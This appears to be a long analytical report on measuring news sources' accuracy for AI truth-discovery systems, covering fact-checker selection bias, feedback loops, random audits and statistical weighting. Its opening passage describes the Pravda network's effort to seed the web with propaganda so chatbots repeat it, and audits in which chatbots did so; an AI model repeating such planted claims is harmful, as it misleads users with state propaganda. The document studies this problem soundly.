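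A program that counted each site in the Pravda network separately could mistake one Telegram post for dozens of confirmations. Now that researchers have identified the network, a developer can count it as a single source. This is harder once its claims spread elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X. A local website that took a claim from one of those Wikipedia articles would look like an independent source.

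Researchers disagree about how much the network influences chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network is practicing "LLM grooming", or filling the web with propaganda so that models will repeat it. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

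*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much less. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about things that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame these "data voids", topics with little reliable information, more than deliberate manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

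Ten of their 13 questions were narrow or came from NewsGuard, so easier questions probably do not explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. The two groups also tested different sets of chatbots and counted answers differently. Data voids are a serious problem for truth discovery whether or not anyone created them on purpose, because they lack independent sources to outvote the copies.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a newer audit published by the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026, focuses on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers attributed the claim to someone else or cast doubt on it. Claude presented it as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

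People asking ordinary news questions are much less likely to encounter the network. Neuhann reports in *Blackbox KI-Sprachmodelle* that a Berlin think tank put 675 news queries to five AI systems and examined more than 4,800 source links. Claude linked to Pravda sites only seven times, but in a May 2025 NewsGuard audit, it had not cited the network at all when it repeated false claims. A developer would have to repeat these tests as models and search tools change.

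Excluding known propaganda sites solves only part of the problem. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim stayed about the same, at 10 and 13 out of 34, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. One possible reason is that other sites had already repeated the claims.

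Tracing each report to its origin may work better than blocking sites one by one. GDI asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. In one answer, Mistral said Russia had taken it. Claude said that all the reports it found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. A developer could apply the same reasoning to source ratings by counting all those reports as one.

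## How exposure changes which claims get checked

Truth discovery programs work best when they start from facts that someone has checked, but fact-checkers choose claims to correct falsehoods that could do damage, not to measure how accurate a source is. A falsehood usually does more damage if many people see it, so when an AI assistant makes a newspaper more prominent, checkers may look at more of its stories, or at different ones. The newspaper's accuracy record can then change even if its reporting stays the same.

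### How fact-checkers choose

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says that each morning a member of staff follows senior politicians' broadcast interviews while colleagues search newspapers, websites and social media. AI tools monitor transcripts of television, radio and podcasts. According to *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, technology narrows the claims to several dozen, and Full Fact writes at most ten full checks a day.

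A claim has to be checkable, which rules out opinions. Among checkable claims, Full Fact (2025) gives a lot of weight to prominence, and would usually check a claim by the Prime Minister on national radio before one by a councillor on local radio. It is also more likely to check a claim that people keep repeating. For example, it has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases. It also considers how much harm a claim could do, whether it is going viral, whether readers have asked about it, and whether Meta's fact-checking programme covers it.

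Some of Full Fact's criteria can favor less prominent claims. It asks whether it is checking a wide range of sources from across the political spectrum, and whether it has covered the topic recently. It has no formula for combining its criteria. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024), a study of AI tools for choosing claims, calls the choice subjective and even personal.

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets out a more formal method, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have used in trials since 2024. It asks three main questions:

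1. If people believed the claim, would they have a substantially false idea of what happened?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

The number of people who must believe a claim before it causes harm depends on the kind of harm. One believer was enough for an attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that a conspiracy theory had linked to child abuse, but a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands.

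Exposure matters mainly in the second question, where checkers look at how far the claim has spread and how people have responded to it. If they have no direct evidence that people believe it, they consider five things that make a claim more convincing, including repetition and the apparent credibility of its source. If an assistant cites the Gazette so often that people come to see it as an authority, a mistake in the Gazette is more likely to qualify for a check than the same mistake would have been before. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but it makes the Gazette's accuracy record depend on how well known it is.

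The first question also screens out small errors. If a newspaper gets the type of plane wrong but reports the rest of a crash correctly, the error counts as having no potential for harm. Most of the newspaper errors in Maier's surveys were similarly minor, so a record based on this method would leave them out.

Fact-checkers also drop some investigations that are inconclusive or find nothing false, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026). Three of the report's four authors work at Full Fact. The report also says that fact-checkers do not check a random sample of public claims. Published checks therefore lean towards false claims and clear-cut cases.

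Checkers choose which claims to investigate and which results to publish, and the effects of these choices multiply. If checkers are four times as likely to investigate a false claim as a true one, and 2.5 times as likely to publish the result if the claim is false, then a false claim is ten times as likely to get a published verdict.

### How much they can check

Ten checks a day would add up to 3,650 a year. The Gazette alone, at 1,000 checkable statements a month, prints 12,000.

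*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026. The number had risen from about 180 at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024 before falling. Ten projects opened in 2025, and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post gave up its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when Glenn Kessler, who ran it, took a buyout.

The remaining organisations cover fewer subjects. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* surveyed 141 of them and found a decline in every topic category. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025. For media reporting, the category closest to a newspaper's accuracy, the share fell from 67.9% to 51.8%. The network says it is unclear whether organisations had less money or chose to narrow their scope.

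A website that publishes false claims about the climate would probably have failed fewer checks in 2025 than in 2024, even if it published the same number of false claims.

New subjects also take up fact-checkers' time. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that confirmed or suspected AI-generated content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Unless Full Fact's total output grew, this left less time for everything else, including ordinary newspaper stories.

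### What selection does to a record

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared two collections of Donald Trump's statements from his first term. The Washington Post tried to review everything he said in public, and its database listed 30,573 false or misleading statements. PolitiFact used its normal criteria, such as whether a statement was significant and whether others were likely to repeat it, and published 938 checks. Someone who counted false statements would judge Trump much less honest from the Post's data than from PolitiFact's, mainly because the Post checked far more statements.

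The two organisations also chose different statements to check. PolitiFact had rated 513 of the statements half true or worse, and 116 of these (22.6%) were missing from the Post's much longer list. Other fact-checkers overlapped less. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the statements and Snopes eight. Snopes chooses mainly by reader interest, and FactCheck.org usually stops working on a claim once it appears to be true.

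When two organisations did check the same statement, they almost always agreed on whether it was basically true or false. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checking deserves confidence, and their evidence supports this for individual verdicts. But neither the Post's database nor PolitiFact's collection shows what share of Trump's statements were false. The Post left out true statements. PolitiFact checks some true statements, but it chooses what to check partly by whether a statement sounds wrong.

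Suppose an invented source, the Gazette, makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Fact-checkers publish verdicts on 2% of its false claims and 0.2% of its true ones. On average, that gives 1 verdict of "false" and 1.9 of "true", so 34% of the verdicts are "false" even though only 5% of the claims are false.

Then an AI assistant starts citing the Gazette more, and fact-checkers watch it more closely. They now check 8% of its false claims and 0.4% of its true ones. The averages rise to 4 verdicts of "false" and 3.8 of "true", and the share of "false" verdicts rises to 51%, even though the Gazette's accuracy hasn't changed.

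In general, if e is the share of a source's claims that are false, and r is how many times likelier a false claim is to be checked than a true one, the share of verdicts that are "false" is

er/(er + 1 − e).

Here e stays at 0.05 while r rises from 10 to 20. If r had stayed at 10 and the Gazette had made 100 false claims instead of 50, the share would have been 53%. A developer who saw only the verdicts could hardly tell whether a paper had become twice as inaccurate or just better known.

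Exposure could also have other effects, depending on how it changes the two checking probabilities. The table shows four examples for the same 1,000 claims.

| Case | False claims checked | True claims checked | "False" verdicts | "True" verdicts | Share "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra exposure | 2% | 0.2% | 1 | 1.9 | 34% |
| Checkers focus more on errors | 8% | 0.4% | 4 | 3.8 | 51% |
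| Both probabilities rise fourfold | 8% | 0.8% | 4 | 7.6 | 34% |
| Checkers also examine routine claims | 4% | 2% | 2 | 19 | 10% |

In the third case the share of "false" verdicts stays the same, but their number quadruples. A rater that counts failed checks, as Media Bias/Fact Check does, would still lower the Gazette's rating. In the fourth case the Gazette looks more accurate after it becomes prominent. This could happen if checkers notice an obscure paper only when it prints something outrageous, but check a famous paper's ordinary stories too.

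The record's response to exposure, h, could be positive or negative. Published verdicts cannot show which, because they leave out the claims that nobody checked.

### How an AI system can influence the choice

AI tools already help fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Full Fact uses its tools especially to find claims that match ones it has already checked. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work, and 77.4% used AI for research or gathering information, which can include much more than finding claims.

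A tool that looks for repeats of known mistakes is more likely to catch those than new ones. Suppose the Gazette repeats a well-known mistake about waiting lists, and the county paper makes a new one about a local clinic. The tool can flag the Gazette's mistake straight away, but it has nothing to match the county paper's mistake against. Two papers with the same number of errors could therefore end up with different records.

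An assistant's citations may make a claim more likely to be checked by bringing it to more people's attention, since fact-checkers say they consider how many people a claim reaches. This is a reasonable inference, but Full Fact's published criteria do not mention AI citations. They mention online sharing, print and broadcast coverage, and posts that users flag.

The effect may also be small, because fact-checkers can count how often people share a post in public, but people read an assistant's answers in private. If the assistant repeats a Gazette story to 50,000 people and none of them posts about it, fact-checkers may never learn that the story has spread. The Gazette's exposure would then rise without much change in the chance that its stories get checked.

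Questions to chatbots could have a similar effect. People already ask Grok whether posts on X are true. Some may then send the same question to a fact-checker such as Full Fact, which takes readers' requests into account, or a fact-checker may notice that many people are asking about one post. An AI company could also give fact-checkers a list of the claims its users ask about most. That is probably rare, since only 2.9% of the organisations surveyed had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025.

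Chatbots' mistakes can also attract attention. Some of the 112 fact-checks that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed were of false statements by chatbots. If a chatbot repeats an error from the Gazette, a check of the chatbot's answer could lead back to the newspaper. This is also an inference, and the effect would be limited to sources that chatbots use.

### When past findings decide where to look

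Checking can also reinforce itself, because a fact-checker who finds an error in a newspaper would naturally look there again. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a similar problem in software that tells police where to patrol.

One model of predictive policing has one officer, two districts and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. The balls represent the software's record of past crimes. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour, so a district with more recorded crimes gets more patrols. If the officer finds a crime on patrol, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

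If both districts have the same crime rate, the division of patrols settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible division is equally likely. The software never detects that the districts are the same, because it receives little data from the one where it sends few patrols.

If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although the correct division would be about 48% to 52%. A visit to that district is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes further visits more likely.

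This shift can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, a rough calculation that ignores chance shows that the officer would have to find about 1,400 crimes to reach a 40/60 split, and about 350 billion to reach 10/90. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few patrols would matter more than the difference between the districts.

The effect is faster when the rates are further apart or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug use. In their urn model, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the busier district, which should have received 56.7% of them.

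Residents' crime reports reduce the problem because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the correct share of patrols for the second district is 52.4%. The paper's formula gives it 53.6% in the long run if reports and patrol findings have equal weight, and about 62% if patrol findings have 90% of the weight.

A fact-checker could fall into the same pattern. Suppose 5% of the Gazette's statements and 10% of the county paper's are wrong. The checker draws an error from a list of past errors, checks a statement from the paper that made it, and adds any new error to the list. If the list starts with ten errors from each paper, then after about 900 more, roughly 90% of the listed errors will be from the county paper. A simple count would make the county paper look nine times as bad as the Gazette, although its error rate is only twice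 as high.

The error rate per check would still be about right in this model, because the checker examines whatever statement comes up. The Gazette's rate would be less precise, because fewer of its statements would be checked. A developer who divides errors by checks therefore avoids the worst of the urn problem, as long as the checker picks statements at random within each paper.

The comparison with policing fails here because, in the model, an officer on patrol comes across crimes at the true rate, while a fact-checker often starts with a claim that already looks wrong. Even the error rate per check can therefore be misleading, as in the example of the 1,000 claims.

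Ensign and colleagues assume in their model that residents report crimes at the true rate, regardless of where the police go. They suspect that this assumption makes their results look better than they should. It is even less realistic for newspapers, because readers can report only the errors they see. Any extra complaints that the assistant's citations bring the Gazette could therefore strengthen the loop instead of weakening it.

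Other differences make a runaway loop less likely. An officer who was not in a district cannot go back and watch what happened there, but a newspaper's old stories usually remain in its archive, so a checker can audit a random sample of them later. Fact-checkers also have reasons to move on from a source they have checked many times, such as Full Fact's interest in new topics and a wide range of sources. They are unlikely to check only one newspaper, but they could easily check some papers much more than those papers' error rates justify.

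### Retractions in prominent journals

Scientific journals provide some evidence on whether more visible work gets more scrutiny. Journals retract papers when the findings are no longer trustworthy, or when the authors have plagiarised or broken ethical rules. In *Retracted Science and the Retraction Index*, Fang and Casadevall (2011) compared each journal's number of retractions per 1,000 published papers with its impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year.

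Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011) describes a study that covered ten years and 17 journals with impact factors from 2 to 53.5. Journals with higher impact factors retracted a larger share of their papers (p < 0.0001).

Prominent journals may have more retractions partly because more people read their papers, so someone is more likely to spot a problem. Times Higher Education's *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions* reports that Fang and Casadevall gave this as a partial explanation. But prominent journals may also publish more bad papers. A paper in a famous journal can make a career, which gives scientists a stronger reason to cut corners or commit fraud. These journals also favour neat results, while real experiments are often messy. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, Fang said that scrutiny and incentives were both likely to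 contribute.

Editors may also differ in how readily they retract flawed papers. An earlier study by Cokol and colleagues, which Retraction Watch also discusses, suggested that high- and low-impact journals were about equally good at catching flawed papers before publication, but that low-impact journals were less likely to retract them afterwards. If so, a low retraction rate could mean that a journal leaves its flawed papers in print.

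Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, tested the scrutiny explanation with 2,047 retracted papers. If readers examine prominent journals more closely, those journals should retract bad papers sooner. Journals with higher impact factors did retract papers sooner in cases of misconduct, but the correlation was only −0.12, so impact factor explained about 1% of the variation in time to retraction. For all retractions together, there was no significant relationship. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which looked at 225 retracted papers on ear, nose and throat medicine, found that journals with higher impact factors took longer to retract papers.

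These results are evidence against a large effect on speed. They are weaker evidence on whether scrutiny affects the chance that a bad paper is ever caught, because both studies include only papers that journals eventually retracted. Suppose readers catch 40 of every 100 bad papers in a famous journal and 10 of every 100 in an obscure one, and retraction takes three years on average in both. The famous journal would have four times as many retractions for the same number of bad papers, but a comparison of delays would find no difference.

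The link between prominence and retraction has also changed over time. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in 17 of 18 disease categories, retracted papers from 2020 to 2022 were less likely than papers in general to be in high-impact journals. High-impact journals published 18.0% of all COVID-19 papers but only 5.6% of the retracted ones.

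Less prominent journals may have published more bad papers in those years, or checkers may have become better at finding them. Publishers now sometimes retract papers in bulk. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* says that Hindawi, a Wiley subsidiary, retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023. The number of bulk retractions probably depends more on the publisher's decision to investigate than on how many people read each paper.

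A developer who rated journals by their retractions would have marked down the prominent ones in 2011 and the less prominent ones a decade later. To find out how much of the difference in retractions at either time was due to bad papers, someone would have to check papers from both kinds of journal equally thoroughly.

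## Random audits and weighting for unequal checking

A developer can check newspapers equally thoroughly by drawing claims at random from everything they published. Keeping the fact-checkers' existing verdicts and adjusting them for the claims they did not check takes less work, but the adjustment requires information that the verdicts alone do not contain.

### Drawing claims at random

To audit the Gazette, a developer would list all 12,000 checkable statements it printed in a year and pick 400 at random. Every statement would have the same 1-in-30 chance of being picked, whether an AI assistant repeated it to a million people or nobody read it. If 5% of the paper's statements are wrong, the sample will contain about 20 errors. If the assistant then makes the Gazette famous and its reporting stays the same, the next audit should also find about 20. Random selection would therefore add nothing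 to h, the record's response to exposure.

A random audit works only if the checkers reach and record a verdict on every claim in the sample. If they skip dull claims, or drop an investigation that finds nothing false, as fact-checkers sometimes do, the remaining claims are no longer a random sample.

The main drawback is the time that checking takes. The table assumes a 5% error rate and the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' forecaster needed with AI assistance. The margins are for 95% confidence.

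| Claims audited | Margin of error (percentage points) | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 | 22 |
| 400 | ±2.1 | 87 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 | 217 |
| 2,200 | ±0.9 | 477 |

Comparing two papers takes more claims than these margins suggest, because chance affects both results. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of claims needed from each paper is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

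Telling a 5% error rate from a 7% one takes about 2,200 claims from each paper, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. At ten checks a day, Full Fact would need 220 days to check one paper's claims. With 400 claims from each, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 22%. Larger differences take far fewer claims to detect, and 430 from each paper are enough to tell 5% from 10%.

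Checking several claims from the same story saves time, but errors tend to cluster within stories. If a reporter misreads a council document, three or four statements may be wrong at once. Suppose checkers take ten claims from each of 40 stories, and the correlation between errors in the same story is 0.1. The 400 claims then provide only as much information as about 210 claims drawn independently.

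An AI judge would be cheaper than people, but Bosse and colleagues estimated that their AI judges got 4.9% of verdicts wrong, which is about as high as the error rate the developer wants to measure.

### Dividing by the checking probability

The developer could instead use the verdicts that fact-checkers have already published and give more weight to the kinds of claims they rarely check. If a claim had a 2% chance of a published verdict, it stands for itself and 49 others like it, so it counts as 50 claims. The estimated number of false claims is

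sum of 1/π over all the false claims that were checked,

where π is each claim's checking probability. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Here the checking probability has to cover both the decision to investigate and the decision to publish.

In the earlier example, 50 of the Gazette's 1,000 claims were false. Fact-checkers published an average of 1 "false" verdict and 1.9 "true" ones before the assistant began citing the paper more, and 4 and 3.8 afterwards. Dividing these by the checking probabilities gives

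- before: 1/0.02 = 50 false claims and 1.9/0.002 = 950 true ones
- after: 4/0.08 = 50 false claims and 3.8/0.004 = 950 true ones.

The estimated error rate is 5% both times, although the share of "false" verdicts rose from 34% to 51%.

These are averages, and a single year could look very different. Before the extra exposure, there is about a 36% chance that fact-checkers publish no "false" verdicts, which would make the estimate zero. Two such verdicts would give an estimate of 100 false claims. Large weights cause this instability. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a medical example in which doctors had verified 109 of 111 patients in one group, so each verified patient counted as only 1.02 patients. Here, a checked true claim that had a 0.2% chance of a verdict counts as 500 claims.

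The checking probability must also account for whether the claim is false. If the developer knows only that fact-checkers published 7.8 verdicts per 1,000 claims after the exposure rose, and uses 0.78% for every claim, the estimate is 4/0.0078, or 513 false claims out of 1,000. This is the same 51% as before weighting, because equal weights don't change the proportions.

Outdated probabilities also distort the estimated error rate. If the developer keeps using 2% and 0.2% after the assistant has made the Gazette prominent, the estimates are 200 false claims and 1,900 true ones. The error rate then appears to be 9.5%, nearly twice the real figure, and the whole increase comes from the Gazette's greater exposure.

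The right probabilities are hard to work out because the 2% is the number of false claims with a verdict divided by the total number of false claims, and the developer is still trying to find that total. A random audit could supply it, but the audit would also give the error rate directly. Weighting is therefore most useful when someone sets the checking probabilities in advance.

### Verification bias in medicine

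Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Doctors can confirm some cancers only with a biopsy, and they mostly take biopsies from patients whose scans look abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Disease found |
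|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, 55 of 115 (48%) have the disease. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, takes the disease rate among biopsied patients in each scan group and applies it to everyone in that group. It gives about 67 cases among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, or 117 of 500 patients (23%). The correction also lowers the estimated share of cases that the scan catches from 91% (50 of 55) to 57% (67 of 117).

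The calculation is the same as dividing by the probability of being checked, which is 75% after an abnormal scan and 10% after a normal one. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that this assumes the disease affects who gets a biopsy only through the scan and other recorded information. A fact-checker who investigates claims because they look doubtful could meet this condition by recording how doubtful every claim looked, including the unchecked ones. Dropping an investigation because the claim turned out to be true would violate the condition, since the decision to publish would then depend on whether the claim was true.

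Cronin and Vickers mainly worry about rare findings. If biopsies had found disease in two of the 40 patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected share of cases caught would have been 77%. With one, it would have been 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their diagnosis verified. After correction, the results were about as imprecise as those of a fully verified study of 100 people. The method was more stable in a real study of heart scans, which had found 32 missed cases, so a few more or fewer would have made little difference.

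A newspaper's routine statements are like the normal scans, because each is unlikely to be wrong but there are a great many. A developer can plan for this by having people check random samples of both the statements an AI system flags as doubtful and those it does not. Suppose the system reads all 12,000 of the Gazette's statements and flags 1,000. Of those, 450 are wrong, as are 150 of the 11,000 it did not flag.

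If people can check 400 statements, checking about 112 flagged and 288 unflagged ones gives the most precise estimate, matching a simple random audit of about 870 statements. Most of the checks go to unflagged statements because each one sampled represents many more. If the AI system wrongly flags more statements from prominent papers, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, since people make the final judgment on every sampled statement and the developer knows the checking probabilities.

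### Claims that nobody checks

Weighting cannot correct for a group of claims that had no chance of being checked. Computer scientists study this as part of the selective labels problem, in which someone's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if the judge releases them. Developers of AI systems still struggle with the problem, which D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one.

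Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use differences between decision-makers to evaluate an algorithm when outcomes are known only for released defendants. They call the method contraction. Suppose cases are assigned to judges at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. The lenient judge's cases include outcomes for many people whom the stricter judge would have detained. Researchers can have an algorithm detain some of the defendants the lenient judge released, until the release rate falls to 70%, then compare its results with the stricter judge's.

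Fact-checkers choose their own claims, so the comparison would be fair only if a developer first sent them random batches of claims. A developer who can arrange that could usually run a random audit instead.

Even the most lenient judge may release no one from some groups, so their outcomes are not observed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. They suggest trusting the experts where they nearly always make the same decision. If the estimated chance of learning the outcome is below 5%, their method treats the experts' prediction as the true answer.

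They tried this on the first report about each of 47,305 children made to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The method made little difference to overall performance on the real data, which contained few cases that staff were almost certain to screen out. It helped much more on partly artificial data in which the staff's confident decisions were correct by design.

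The newspaper equivalent would be to assume that claims are true if fact-checkers never look at them. That is risky because fact-checkers often skip a claim because it is harmless, without judging whether it is true. Suppose they ignore the Gazette's sports pages, which contain 300 of its 1,000 claims and 30 of its 50 errors. The true error rate is 5%, but perfect weighting of the other 700 claims gives 20/700, or 2.9%, and assuming that the sports claims are all true lowers the estimate to 2%.

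Without any assumption about the sports pages, the developer can say only that the error rate is between 2% and 32%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives exact estimates only if the recorded data account for the selection and every case has some chance of having its outcome observed. Otherwise, it gives only a range, and only for certain measures of error.

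Unrecorded reasons for checking are a problem even when every claim has some chance of being checked. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons produces misleading evaluations. A fact-checker might investigate a Gazette story because a council employee phoned to say it was wrong, and that call would not appear in the developer's data. Suppose the developer knows only that false claims were between 5 and 40 times as likely as true ones to get a published verdict. The 51% share of "false" verdicts would then be consistent with any error rate from 2.6% to about 17%.

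### Correcting the urn

In the urn model of predictive policing, patrols drift towards one district. Ensign and colleagues prevent this by having the software draw a second ball from the urn whenever an officer finds a crime. The software adds a new ball to record the crime only if the second ball is a different colour from the first.

Suppose 90% of the balls belong to district A, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. Over 1,000 days, the officer makes about 900 visits to A and finds 90 crimes, and makes 100 visits to B and finds 10. The second ball belongs to B 10% of the time, so the software records 9 of the 90 crimes in A. The second ball belongs to A 90% of the time, so the software records 9 of the 10 crimes in B. The new records show equal crime rates even though A had nine times as many patrols.

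In general, if a is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is

a × A's crime rate × (1 − a) for A, and (1 − a) × B's crime rate × a for B.

The shares cancel, so the two districts gain balls in proportion to their crime rates. Ensign and colleagues describe the rule as a version of Horvitz–Thompson weighting that discards records instead of giving them smaller weights. In their Oakland simulations, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the right division of patrols. They also filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions then varied around the right division but were still noisy.

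The Gazette has a 5% error rate and the county paper has 10%, so the corrected list of past errors would settle at one Gazette error for every two from the county paper. The rule would then discard 60% of the errors the checker finds, while weighting would use all of them. In either case, the accuracy record should keep every verdict, because the correction is needed only for deciding where to look next.

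The second draw applies only to crimes found on patrol, not to crimes residents report, so readers' complaints about a newspaper would need a separate correction. Ensign and colleagues also say their solutions might not work if patrols do not find crimes at the true rate. The rule would therefore not help if a fact-checker picks the most doubtful claims within each newspaper.

### Which claims to draw from

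Readers may care more about the errors in what people read than about the error rate of everything a paper prints. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) focuses on what people see on social media platforms. The fact-checking organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in October 2025. They drew random samples weighted by views, with 500 posts per platform in each of four countries. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.

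Professional fact-checkers labelled each post, and a second checker independently reviewed 100 of every 500. The estimated share of misinformation was 25.0% on TikTok (95% interval 22.6% to 27.5%) and 1.0% on LinkedIn. The intervals account for both disagreement between checkers and sampling error.

Weighting by views makes sense for measuring what people see on a platform, but it would make a source's accuracy record depend on exposure again. Suppose 10,800 of the Gazette's 12,000 yearly statements are routine, with a 4% error rate, and 1,200 are about court cases, with a 14% error rate. The overall error rate is 5%. If an AI assistant starts citing the court stories so often that each statement in them gets nine times as many readers as a routine one, the readership-weighted error rate rises to 9%, even though the Gazette's reporting hasn't changed.

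One sample can provide both figures. If the developer draws 400 statements in proportion to readership, about 200 will be routine and 200 will come from court stories. The routine statements should contain about 8 errors and the court statements about 28, which gives the 9% rate. Each routine statement in the sample represents 54 in the archive, and each court statement represents 6. The estimated total is therefore 8 × 54 + 28 × 6 = 600 errors in 12,000 statements, or 5%. The developer can show readers the 9% and use the 5% for the anchor.

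An audit's results also depend on the list from which the developer draws. Science Feedback searched for posts with about 100 keywords per language, half of them neutral and half either ambiguous or typical of misinformation. Its 25% figure therefore describes posts on sensitive topics, not everything on TikTok. A developer auditing a newspaper should draw from its complete archive. If an AI company sampled from its own search index instead, it could miss stories its assistant rarely retrieves, so retrieval frequency would affect the audit even if every draw were random.

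### Claims that checkers can't settle

A random sample will include some claims that nobody can verify, such as an anonymous official's account of a private meeting. Suppose an audit of 400 Gazette claims finds 342 true, 18 false, and 40 that can't be settled. The error rate is 4.5% of all the claims or 5% of the settled ones. If every unsettled claim were false, it would be 14.5%. Since neither of the first two rates shows whether the unsettled claims are true, the developer should report the number of unsettled claims separately and calculate the error rate the same way for every source.

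Including or excluding unverifiable posts can greatly change the measured share of misinformation. Science Feedback includes these posts, which are mostly opinion and commentary. Excluding them would raise TikTok's figure from 25% to about 44%, according to a rough calculation from the other percentages in Science Feedback's report.

Political statements contain even less that anyone can check. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) collected every statement by a group of members of parliament that the main Italian news agencies reported. A machine-learning program picked out the verifiable statements, and the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica identified the incorrect ones. Pagella Politica normally chooses statements partly by how much media attention they get. For ten weeks, it instead chose by lottery which of the group's incorrect statements to publish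 fact-checks about.

Three samples covering 86 politicians contained 62,918 statements, of which 2,257 were verifiable and 448 were incorrect. The error rate was 20% of verifiable statements but only 0.7% of all statements. This was closer to a complete count than to a random audit, because the lottery only chose among statements already found to be wrong. It avoided selection by prominence among the statements the agencies reported, although the program could have missed some verifiable ones.

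Even checking every verifiable statement gives only a rough error rate for each person. The 86 politicians made an average of 26 such statements, so an individual error rate of about 20% would have a typical chance error of 8 percentage points. A larger audit could not reduce that error, because there were no more statements to check. For sources like these, a developer would have to collect statements over a longer period or pull each score towards the average for similar sources.

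## When AI systems help decide what is true

The audits described above leave the final verdict to people, who need about 13 minutes per claim. An AI system could settle the same claims for a few cents each. But a model finds some sources more easily than others and accepts some more readily. If its verdicts go into the accuracy record, and that record sets the ratings the model uses to choose sources, the record may end up confirming the trust the model started with.

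### A circle in Tarnbrook

Suppose the Gazette reports that repairs to the town hall cost £400,000, and the county paper reports £600,000. An AI judge searches for evidence. The Gazette's story ranks first, partly because the Gazette has a higher trust rating, and the judge rules that the figure was £400,000 without anyone checking the invoice. The ruling counts as a correct claim for the Gazette and an error for the county paper, so the Gazette's rating rises and its stories rank higher in the next search.

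Existing trust can affect the verdict in three places. The search may retrieve more evidence from trusted sources. The name on a document may sway how the judge weighs it. If a person makes the final decision, they may first read the model's summary and links.

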